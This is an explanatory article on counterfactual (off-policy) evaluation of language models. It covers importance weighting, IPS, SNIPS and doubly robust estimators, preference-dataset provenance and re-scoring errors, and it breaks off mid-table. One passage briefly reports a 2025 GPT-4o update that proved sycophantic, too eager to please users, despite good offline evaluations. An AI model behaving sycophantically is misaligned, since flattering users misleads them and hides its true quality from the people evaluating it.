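# Counterfactual evaluation of language models when the data-generating policy is unknown or mixed

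## What is counterfactual evaluation of a language model?

Counterfactual evaluation, or off-policy evaluation, is a family of statistical methods that use records of what one decision-making system did to estimate how well a different system would perform. For language models, each record holds a prompt, the response that some earlier model wrote, and a judgement of that response, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. The methods estimate the average judgement that another model's responses would receive on the same kind of prompts.

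Suppose a company has 20,000 human ratings of answers from its older chatbots. It has trained a new chatbot and wants to know what average rating it would get, but collecting more human ratings is expensive. The average of the old ratings describes the old chatbots. The individual ratings can still help, because the new chatbot would often give some of the same answers and almost never give others. An analyst can therefore give more weight to the ratings of answers the new chatbot is likely to give.

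Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, ask whether people must label a new dataset after every round of training, or whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model. The statistical problem is older than language models. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, take their examples from advertising, news and medicine. A website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fared under one treatment, but not how the same patient would have fared under another.

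### Policies, propensities and weights

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ and prompt $x$. A language model with fixed settings is a policy, and a change of system prompt or sampling temperature makes it a different one. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the same definition for search rankings, recommender systems and language-model interfaces. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the model or blend of models that wrote the responses in the log. The target policy, $\pi$, is the model under evaluation. Its policy value is the average reward $r$ (a rating, a win or a completed task) that it would earn on a stated set of prompts:

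$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r\,]$$

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Most work in this area treats the complete response as a single action. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on training models from human feedback, gives the usual reason, which is that the reward is for the full text, not for individual tokens.

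The propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave the logged response to its prompt, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. The importance weight is the target policy's probability of that response divided by the propensity, $w = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$. A weight of 3 means the target policy is three times as likely to give this response as the logging policy was. Because both probabilities are products over tokens, small per-token differences compound. For a 200-token response, the weight is about 52 if the target model gives each token a probability 2% higher than the logging model does, and about 0.018 if each is 2% lower.

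Weighting works only under two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that the logging policy must be able to produce any response the target policy can produce, so $\pi_0(y \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(y \mid x) > 0$. A logging model that samples from its full vocabulary meets this condition in theory, because it gives every possible text a positive probability. In practice, the probability must also be large enough for the target policy's responses to appear in a log of realistic size.

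The other condition is that there is no confounding, which occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both which model answers and how people judge the answer. Dudík and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the context and the action, here the prompt and the response. The assumption fails if, say, a company routes paying customers to its better model, paying customers rate more harshly, and the log does not record who paid.

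### The four basic estimators

The direct method does without weights. An analyst obtains a reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, which may be a statistical model trained on the logged ratings or an automatic judge (a language model that grades responses), and averages its predictions over the target policy's responses. With a handful of advertisements one can sum over every possible action, as Dudík and colleagues do. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, average over $N$ fresh responses $\tilde y_j$ from the target model:

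$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat r(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses no reward model. It is the average of the $n$ logged rewards times their importance weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

Self-normalized IPS (SNIPS) divides the same sum by the total of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

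The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the direct method and adds a weighted average of the reward model's errors on the logged data:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i, y_i)\bigr)$$

IPS and SNIPS require only the target model's probabilities for existing text. The direct method requires only new text generated by that model, and DR requires both.

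### A worked example with two responses

Suppose the prompt "Can I freeze cooked rice?" has only two possible responses. Response A is just "yes". Response B also explains how to cool the rice safely. Raters always score A at 0.4 and B at 0.9.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Target policy's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 3 |
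| True rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward model's prediction | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The target policy's true value is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70. The logging policy's true value is 0.50, roughly the plain average of the old ratings.

Now suppose the log has ten ratings, seven of A and three of B.

- Direct method: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56.
- IPS: the weighted ratings sum to 7 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 3 × 3 × 0.9 = 9.5, and dividing by ten gives 0.95.
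- SNIPS: the weights sum to 7 × 0.5 + 3 × 3 = 12.5, and 9.5 / 12.5 = 0.76.
- DR: the reward model is 0.1 too high on A and 0.3 too low on B, so the correction is (7 × 0.5 × (−0.1) + 3 × 3 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.235, and the estimate is 0.56 + 0.235 = 0.795.

Another log of ten would have a different number of B's, so the estimates would change too. The last column, effective sample size, comes up below.

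| B's among ten responses | Direct method | IPS | SNIPS | DR | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 6.0 |

IPS is right on average. The logging policy gives A with probability 0.8 and the estimator multiplies A's rating by 0.4/0.8, so the 0.8 cancels and A contributes 0.4 × 0.4, exactly its share of the target's value. The same happens to B. In general,

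$$\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

This cancellation is the whole proof that IPS is unbiased, and it requires the true propensity in the denominator.

IPS is right on average, but with only ten ratings a single estimate can be far off. Each B in the log adds 2.7 to the weighted sum and each A only 0.2, so the estimate depends mostly on how many B's the log happens to contain. Over all possible logs of ten, the standard deviation of IPS is 0.32. The variance is high when the logging policy rarely gives responses that the target policy gives often. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) gives a rough rule that the variance of IPS grows with the range of the inverse propensities, and warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable when the inverse propensities are very large relative to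 the sample size.

The bottom row of the table has an IPS estimate of 1.20, although no rating is above 0.9. Swaminathan and Joachims identify this defect and a related one in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. If every rater added one point to every score, the true value would rise by exactly 1, but with three B's in the log the IPS estimate would rise by 1.25, the average weight. The weights average 1 in expectation, but rarely in a given sample. SNIPS fixes both defects by dividing the IPS estimate by the actual average weight, so the result always lies between the lowest and highest logged rewards. SNIPS is biased, but the bias vanishes as the log grows. Here it averages 0.67 over all logs of ten, a little below the truth, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.12, compared with 0.32 for IPS.

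A simple correction can do better than SNIPS. Jeunen and Gupta study a variant of IPS that subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. They prove that in large samples SNIPS behaves like this variant with the constant set to the target policy's value, and that another constant is generally better. The best constant has to be estimated from the data, and they still regard SNIPS as a convenient default for very small logs. DR extends the idea by subtracting a separate prediction for each response.

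In the example, DR is correct on average even though its reward model is wrong, because the propensities are correct. It would also be correct with wrong propensities if the reward model were perfect, because every error in the correction term would then be zero. The direct method relies on the reward model alone, so its estimate stays at 0.56 however many ratings the company collects, unless someone improves the model. Its error of 0.14 is smaller than the typical error of IPS with ten ratings, but more than four times as large with a thousand.

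### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses the waste as the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones, and analysts nearly always compute it as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The ESS is $n$ when all weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. In a log with eight A's and two B's, the weights sum to 10 and their squares sum to 20, so the ten ratings have an ESS of $10^2/20 = 5$.

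Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and argue that it rests on too many approximations to be trusted as a measurement. The formula ignores the rewards, can never fall below 1 even when the estimate is worthless, and gives the same answer for IPS and SNIPS. The rice example supports their argument. In a large log, 100 weighted ratings are worth about 67 direct ratings of the target model with SNIPS and about 6 with IPS, but the formula gives 50 for both.

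The top row of the table, where no B appears, is more worrying. All the weights are 0.5 and the ESS is 10, the maximum, but the log has no rating of B, which the target policy would give 60% of the time. About one in nine logs of ten responses would look like this. So although a low ESS is a reliable warning, the ESS can also be high simply because the log lacks responses that the target policy would often give.

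### Pairwise preferences

Much human feedback on language models consists of comparisons. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) distinguishes pointwise evaluation, in which a rater scores one response, from pairwise evaluation. In the pairwise case, the rater sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie, so each record has two responses and one label.

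The usual policy value for such data is a win rate. Xiang and colleagues call one response in each pair the candidate and the other the opponent, and set the reward to 1 if the human preferred the candidate and 0 if not. The value is then the target model's expected win rate against a pool of opponents, so a value of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing which opponents were in the pool. The four formulas apply unchanged, and the weight involves only the candidate's probability, provided the opponents are the same for the log and the target.

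Bhargava and colleagues consider a different case, in which one policy writes both responses. They define the policy's value as the probability that the response it ranks first is the one the human prefers. Ordinary IPS would weight each record by the probability of its ordered pair. They observe that the human's choice depends on which two responses are in the pair, not on their order, so weighting by the probability of the unordered pair is enough. Their method also covers longer lists.

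If A and B are the only possible responses, every pair of distinct responses contains both, so the weight is always 1. If raters prefer B in 80% of comparisons, each vote for B counts 0.6, the target's probability of putting B first, and each vote for A counts 0.4. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and calculating it requires no propensities. With thousands of possible responses, weights are needed again, though they vary less than before.

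### Scarce responses and scarce labels

Dudík and colleagues assume an analyst who has historical data and cannot gather more. That is often untrue for a language model, because anyone with access to the new model can run it on the old prompts for very little money. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treat the main difference between the classical problem and the new one as the low cost of generating text compared with obtaining trustworthy grades. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) starts from the same imbalance, since accurate human raters are expensive and the cheap automatic ones are often inaccurate.

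Generating new replies is therefore a serious alternative to reweighting logged ones, and it can be done without propensities. In 2026 OpenAI described a procedure called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations with users, removes the older model's reply and has a candidate model write a new one. Graders then look for bad behavior in the new replies. In a related test, OpenAI had each of five newer models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and used a language model to grade the results.

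But both are forms of the direct method and share its weakness. If the automatic judge overrates long answers and the new model writes longer ones, the estimate will be too high. The human labels that could reveal this error were collected on the old model's responses. Landesberg and Narayan point out that even when every response is fresh, a judge calibrated on those labels is being applied to a different policy. An evaluator can correct for this by reweighting the judge's errors, as in DR, or by paying people to label a few hundred of the new responses. If the evaluator can afford the new labels, the case for importance weighting is weak.

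Generating new responses cannot always replace reweighting logged ones. If the target model has been retired, for example, it cannot generate anything new. Reweighting can then help only if somebody saved the model's probabilities for the logged responses, because those probabilities are the numerators of the weights.

Developers also can't observe how the person who asked a logged question would have reacted to a regenerated reply, for example by rating it or canceling a subscription. A judge's guess at that reaction may be a poor substitute. After releasing a 2025 update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations had "generally looked good". User reactions aren't a perfect measure of quality either, since OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

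The remaining case is agents, models that act over many steps by running code, browsing or placing orders. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, note that a live trial of a new agent uses up budget and may have irreversible side effects. An evaluator also cannot splice a new model into a recorded run, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this on software-repair tasks by stopping an agent partway, rebuilding its environment and letting a different model continue. After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs departed from the log at the next action, compared with 6 to 35% when the same model continued.

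Weights also work worst here, because they multiply over every step of a run. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) gives an example where live trials would put patients at risk. On 500 patient records, the ESS is 500 for the clinicians' own policy, because all its weights are 1, but about 2 for a language model choosing treatments. That calculation had a denominator for its weights, but Liu and colleagues treat the logging policy as unknown from the start, since the runs in an agent log may come from different models, prompting strategies and versions of the agent.

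## Why are the logging probabilities missing, and can they be recomputed?

Preference datasets, like agent logs, can have an unknown logging policy. The people who assembled the best-known ones wanted text and judgements to train or rank models, and neither purpose requires the probability of each response. Saving it would have taken one extra number per response. Most collectors recorded which model wrote each response, but some published datasets lack even that.

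### Where the data came from

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a large collection of responses, graded by GPT-4, for training open models. For each of 63,967 instructions, they drew four different models at random from a pool of 17, which produced 255,864 responses. The pool had three commercial systems (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bard) and 14 models with published weights. For each response, they also drew a "principle", a short text meant to encourage a quality such as honesty, and added it to the system prompt. The copy on Hugging Face gives the names of the four models used for each instruction. But Cui and colleagues don't mention a temperature when they describe the sampling, and the dataset has no token probabilities.

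Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data is harder to trace. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. The two could come from the same model or from different ones, and the models changed as the project went on:

- A single early model supplied about 86,000 comparisons.
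- Another 54,000 came from a system that generated several candidates, usually 16, and used a preference model (a model trained to predict human choices) to pick the best.
- The last 22,000 came from a succession of models trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic updated these roughly weekly for about five weeks and often ran several at once.

The public files contain the chosen and rejected transcripts without model names. Other researchers have had trouble counting the models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, lists one model in a table, and a similar table in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, leaves the number blank.

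LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model, choose two to compare, or let the site draw two anonymous ones. Vicuna was the default, and Vicuna-13B accounts for 490,712 conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. Visitors who chose different models may have asked different kinds of questions, which could confound comparisons between the models. Each record includes the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of a content filter, but no sampling settings or token probabilities. The records also lack human preferences, so an evaluator would have to add a judge to score the responses.

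In Chatbot Arena, the part of that website where people vote between two anonymous models, the site chooses the pair. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues favor pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. If pair $a$ has $n_a$ votes so far and an estimated variance $\hat\sigma_a^2$, its probability of being next is

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

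With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as a pair with 1,000. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by this probability, which is IPS with true propensities where the action is a pair of models rather than a text. This method needs no text probabilities as long as the models of interest are on the site. For a model that never appeared there, the votes can help only through the responses themselves, and the site's probabilities for choosing pairs don't show how likely each response was.

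The pair probabilities also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform adjusts its sampling weights as it adds and retires models. In 2025 LMArena, as the platform was later called, released about 140,000 conversations held between April and July of that year. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page, they cover 53 models. LMArena's list of key fields includes the two models, the winner and the full conversation, but not sampling settings, token probabilities or pair probabilities.

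That release also includes votes from the site's newer interface, where a visitor can continue the conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side, so the two new responses answer different prompts, and an analyst needs the full history of each side to compute their probabilities. About 70% of votes are the first in their session and don't have this problem.

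Open preference mixes, which developers publish for others to train on, can have clear provenance. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a mix of 200,000 prompts used for the family's reasoning models. Qwen3 32B wrote every "chosen" response, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every "rejected" one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the contents of a more varied Olmo 3 mix: 125,000 pairs of this kind, 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 open models judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

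Anyone can download the two Qwen models and recompute the probabilities of their responses, but nobody judged those responses individually. The label only records which model wrote each response, so a poor answer from the larger model still counts as a win. Even accurate propensities would not make these labels useful for evaluation.

### Four states of knowledge

How an analyst can obtain the denominator of the importance weight depends on what the log records.

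| What the analyst knows | Example | Where the denominator can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the probabilities | Responses that a developer generates and logs during reinforcement learning, as for *Olmo 3* | The log itself |
| The model, but not the probabilities | UltraFeedback, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2025 Arena release | Re-scoring with the named model |
| The pool, but not which model wrote the response | UltraFeedback with the model names removed | Re-scoring with every model in the pool, then averaging by share |
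| Not even the pool | The agent runs that Liu and colleagues describe | A substitute model, or one fitted to the log |

One dataset can fall under several rows. About 82% of UltraFeedback's responses came from models with published weights, so an analyst can re-score them. The rest came from commercial systems, and outsiders cannot re-score them. Because each instruction has four responses, about 58% of instructions have at least one of these. The early part of Anthropic's data came from one known model, but Anthropic never published that model's weights. For the last part of the data, outsiders don't know which model wrote each response or how many models there were.

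Without the model names, each UltraFeedback response needs 17 re-scoring passes instead of one, and three of those are impossible. The logging probability becomes an average over all 17 models, so even for a clumsy answer that almost certainly came from one of the weaker models, it includes the probability that GPT-4 would have written it. Leaving out GPT-4's term may do little harm for that answer but a lot for one that GPT-4 wrote.

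### Selection after sampling

Knowing the model and its probabilities is still not enough if somebody selected among the responses afterwards. The effective logging policy is then the model and the selection together. If a response $y$ has probability $s(x,y)$ of surviving a filter, the responses left in the log follow

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,s(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,s(x,y')}$$

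and $q$, not $\pi_0$, belongs in the denominator. A filter that removes responses to a prompt at random changes nothing, because $s$ is constant and cancels.

Best-of-n sampling, as in the second part of Anthropic's data, can greatly change the probabilities. In the frozen-rice example, the logging policy gives the detailed response B with probability 0.2. If it generates 16 candidates and a preference model always scores B higher, the log will contain B unless all 16 candidates are A. The probability of B rises to $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$, so the correct weight for B falls from 3 to about 0.6, and the correct weight for A rises from 0.5 to about 14.

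Real responses are long, and each has a tiny probability. In that case the best-of-n probability is approximately

$$q(y \mid x) \approx n\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,F(y)^{\,n-1}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's own responses to the prompt that score below $y$. With 16 candidates, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as under the model alone. One at the median becomes 2,048 times less likely. An analyst who has the model, the preference model and the value of $n$ can estimate $F(y)$ by generating a sample of responses and scoring them. Without the preference model, the correction is unavailable.

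Filters are common too. Chiang and colleagues remove Arena conversations that contain names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", to keep the models anonymous. Responses in which a model introduces itself are therefore missing from the data, and reweighting the remaining responses cannot recover them. The Olmo 3 developers filter the chosen responses in their reasoning mix by topic and by mentions of other models' identities, but not the rejected ones, so the two responses in each pair follow different selection rules.

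Selection that depends on the judgement is worse. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the data lacks near-ties. Reweighting by the text alone cannot correct for this, because one comparison may have been kept and another with the same text dropped. During reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 developers drop all the responses to a prompt if they earned the same reward. A log of what remains would have few prompts that the model always solves or never solves. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) adds that postponing long responses has a similar effect, and recommends forming batches without regard to the outcome.

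Developers may also choose which responses to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an algorithm picks the response pairs most worth labelling from a pool of 30 models. The labelled pairs are deliberately unrepresentative of what the models wrote. If the algorithm picks pairs at random with unequal probabilities and records those probabilities, as the Arena's does, an analyst can correct for the selection by weighting each pair by the inverse of its probability. If it always picks the top-ranked pair, the other pairs have probability zero, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

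### Re-scoring

To re-score a response, an analyst runs its text through the model that generated it and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing. It is much faster than generating the response because the model can process all the tokens at once, but it recovers the true propensity only if everything that affected the original probabilities is the same.

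**Temperature and cut-offs.** A model's raw probabilities are usually not the ones that produced the text. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces the raw probability $p(v)$ of each token $v$ with

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Top-p sampling then keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of $p$ and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have raw probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 1 with $p = 0.9$, they become 0.67, 0.33 and exactly 0.

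These settings vary even for one model. The Olmo 3 developers used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in their chat evaluations, but 1.0 for both when sampling for reinforcement learning. If a cut-off discards tokens that hold 5% of the probability at each step, an analyst who ignores it will underestimate the probability of a 200-token response by a factor of about 29,000.

Cut-offs also set some token probabilities to zero. If the logging policy used a cut-off, overlap fails for every response containing a token it excluded. If the target policy uses one, a logged response with even one excluded token has weight zero. If each token in a 200-token response had a 2% chance of being excluded, fewer than 2% of logged responses would keep a positive weight.

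Li and colleagues warn that even saved probabilities may differ from those the inference program sampled from, because of top-p or other processing. They recommend reporting the distribution that produced the token.

**Prompts.** The prompt $x$ includes everything the model saw. For UltraFeedback this includes the principle in the system prompt, and for a commercial chatbot it may include instructions the provider never publishes. Later edits to the text also matter, because if someone has replaced a name with a placeholder, re-scoring gives the probability of text the model did not write. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) lists a flag for redacted personal information among the fields of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

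A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer encodes the finished word as one token. Re-scoring the text would then use a different sequence from the one the model sampled. Li and colleagues avoid this by passing on the original token IDs, which public datasets rarely include. When the logging and target models have different tokenizers, an analyst can compare their probabilities only for the whole response, not token by token. Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it, and one pass scores only one of them.

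A recorded model name may not identify a single version. UltraFeedback's pool includes Bard, a product whose underlying model Google changed. LMArena's data includes "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that OpenAI moved from one version to the next. Dates in the log, if there are any, narrow the possibilities, but once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can use it to compute the probability of a logged response.

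Re-scoring a logged response requires an interface that accepts the finished text and returns a probability for each of its tokens. Many commercial interfaces return only text, or give probabilities only for tokens they have just generated. Landesberg and Narayan caution that even when an interface supports re-scoring, its reliability depends on how the provider implemented it. In their test, re-scoring produced very unequal weights even for a copy of the logging model.

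### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even with the right weights, settings, prompt and tokens, an analyst may compute probabilities that differ from the original ones. Developers discovered how large the differences can be in reinforcement learning, where one program generates responses quickly and another updates the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them to low-level code, numerical precision and the order of additions, which can change the total slightly because computers round after each addition. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks the model uses.

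*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap as a difference in log-probability,

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of the gap was small in each training batch, but for some tokens it came close to 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. Such gaps can change the text. In a Qwen3-8B answer to a math problem, the inference program wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but at the word "that", the training program gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

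The gap is avoidable in principle. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) compared an inference program running Qwen3-8B across four graphics processors with a training program that did not split the model this way. The two programs' probabilities differed persistently under ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but were identical to the last bit when both programs used matching code for the critical operations. Few logs come from such a setup, though. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that with ordinary software, even the number of requests processed together can change the result, and no public dataset records that number.

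The same work tested whether logged probabilities are better than recomputed ones. Its experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems in three ways:

- With matching software, the training reward stayed around 0.93.
- With the inference program's own probabilities, it fell to roughly 0.4.
- With probabilities recomputed by the training program, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to near zero.

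The danger is smaller for evaluation than these failures suggest, because only training feeds each error into the next version of the model. But they are still a reason to save probabilities during sampling. Olmo 3 uses both sets of probabilities, multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the training program's probability to the inference program's, up to a cap.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that a correction of this kind adjusts only the next token given the text so far. Evaluating complete responses requires the product over all tokens, so it matters whether the errors share a direction. If each log-probability in a 1,000-token response is off by 0.01, the weight is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 when the directions are random, and by a factor of about 22,000 when they are all the same.

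Using the wrong version of the model is probably a bigger risk than using the wrong software. Li and colleagues tested the two separately in short training runs on Qwen3-0.6B. One sampler used current weights rounded to 8 bits, and the other used full-precision weights up to 40 updates old. Without correction, final test accuracy was 26.4% with the rounded weights and 0.2% with the old ones, compared with 46.5% when the sampler matched the trainer. Importance weighting raised these figures to 43.2% and 20.9%. This evidence is indirect, because it measures damage to training rather than errors in an evaluation. However, the old weights came from the same training run, and a silently updated chatbot may have changed much more.

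### Substitutes for a closed model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that the logging policy "is not always known" because responses may come from another model or a mix of models. When the true probabilities are unavailable, they substitute those from either an existing well-trained model or a model fine-tuned on the logged responses.

A stand-in model can assign a positive probability to any text, so every weight can be computed. Its probabilities can also separate ordinary answers from bizarre ones, because capable models largely assign higher probabilities to fluent, relevant text. But they don't capture the closed model's typical openings, formatting and refusal wording, or the effects of hidden instructions and cut-offs. For example, a closed model might give a stock refusal half the time, while the stand-in assigns that exact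 text a probability close to zero because it would phrase the refusal differently. The weight would then be far too large for one of the most common responses in the log.

The error also has a predictable direction. If $\hat\pi$ is the stand-in, then on average over responses from the true logging policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}\right] \ge 0$$

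with equality only if the two policies are identical. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A stand-in therefore tends to give logged responses too little probability, which makes their weights too large. An average gap of only 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens, a factor of about 22,000. SNIPS would cancel that factor if it were the same for every response, but it is much larger for the closed model's characteristic phrases than for plain prose. Fine-tuning the stand-in on the log reduces the gap by teaching it some of those phrases.

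A simpler option for very short responses is to sample the closed model repeatedly on the same prompt, if the same version is still available. If it answers "yes" 310 times out of 1,000, the propensity of "yes" is about 0.31. This works for classifications, multiple-choice answers and choices among a few tools, but not for responses of several paragraphs, which would almost never appear twice.

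## How does an error in the logging probabilities become an error in the result?

An analyst who uses a stand-in model, or re-scores a log at the wrong temperature, still gets a number out of IPS. The calculation that proves IPS unbiased also shows how wrong that number is on average. Let $\hat\pi_0$ be the propensities the analyst uses and $\pi_0$ the true ones. For one prompt, the weighted rewards average

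$$\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y)$$

Subtracting the target's true value and averaging over prompts gives the bias:

$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(y \mid x)} - 1\right) r(x,y)\right]$$

In *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove the same formula for recommender systems. The formula averages over the target policy's responses, so an error in the logging probability of a response that the target never gives does not affect the result.

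Underestimating a propensity can do more damage than overestimating it. A propensity that is far too high can at most erase a response's reward, but one that is ten times too low gives the response ten times the weight it should have. The ratio of the true propensity to the one used also appears squared in the variance, so propensities that are too low add noise as well as bias. Small propensities are often the least reliable. On KuaiRec, a public dataset of video recommendations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that rarely shown items had both the lowest estimated propensities and the most uncertain ones.

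### When the error cancels

Let $\rho$ be the ratio of true to used propensity. The bias then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho] - 1\bigr)\,V(\pi) + \text{Cov}_\pi(\rho, r)$$

The covariance is positive if the analyst's propensities are too low mainly on responses that people rate highly. IPS is unbiased if $\rho = 1$ for every response the target policy can produce, or if the two parts of the bias cancel. In a large log the average weight approaches $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]$, so SNIPS removes the first part and leaves a bias of $\text{Cov}_\pi(\rho, r)/\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]$. This remaining bias is zero if $\rho$ is the same for every response or is uncorrelated with the ratings.

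An error that is constant within each prompt may not cancel. Suppose a hidden system prompt changes the logging model's answers to medical questions, and the analyst's propensities are ten times too low on those questions. SNIPS then gives medical questions ten times their proper weight, and the estimate is wrong if the target does better or worse on them than on the rest.

The bias can also change how target policies rank. We can extend the frozen-rice example with a third response, C, which raters always score at 0.6. The true propensities of A, B and C are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, but the analyst uses 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The estimate then gives A a third too much weight and B half the weight it should have.

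| Target policy | True value | IPS on average | SNIPS in a large log |
|---|---|---|---|
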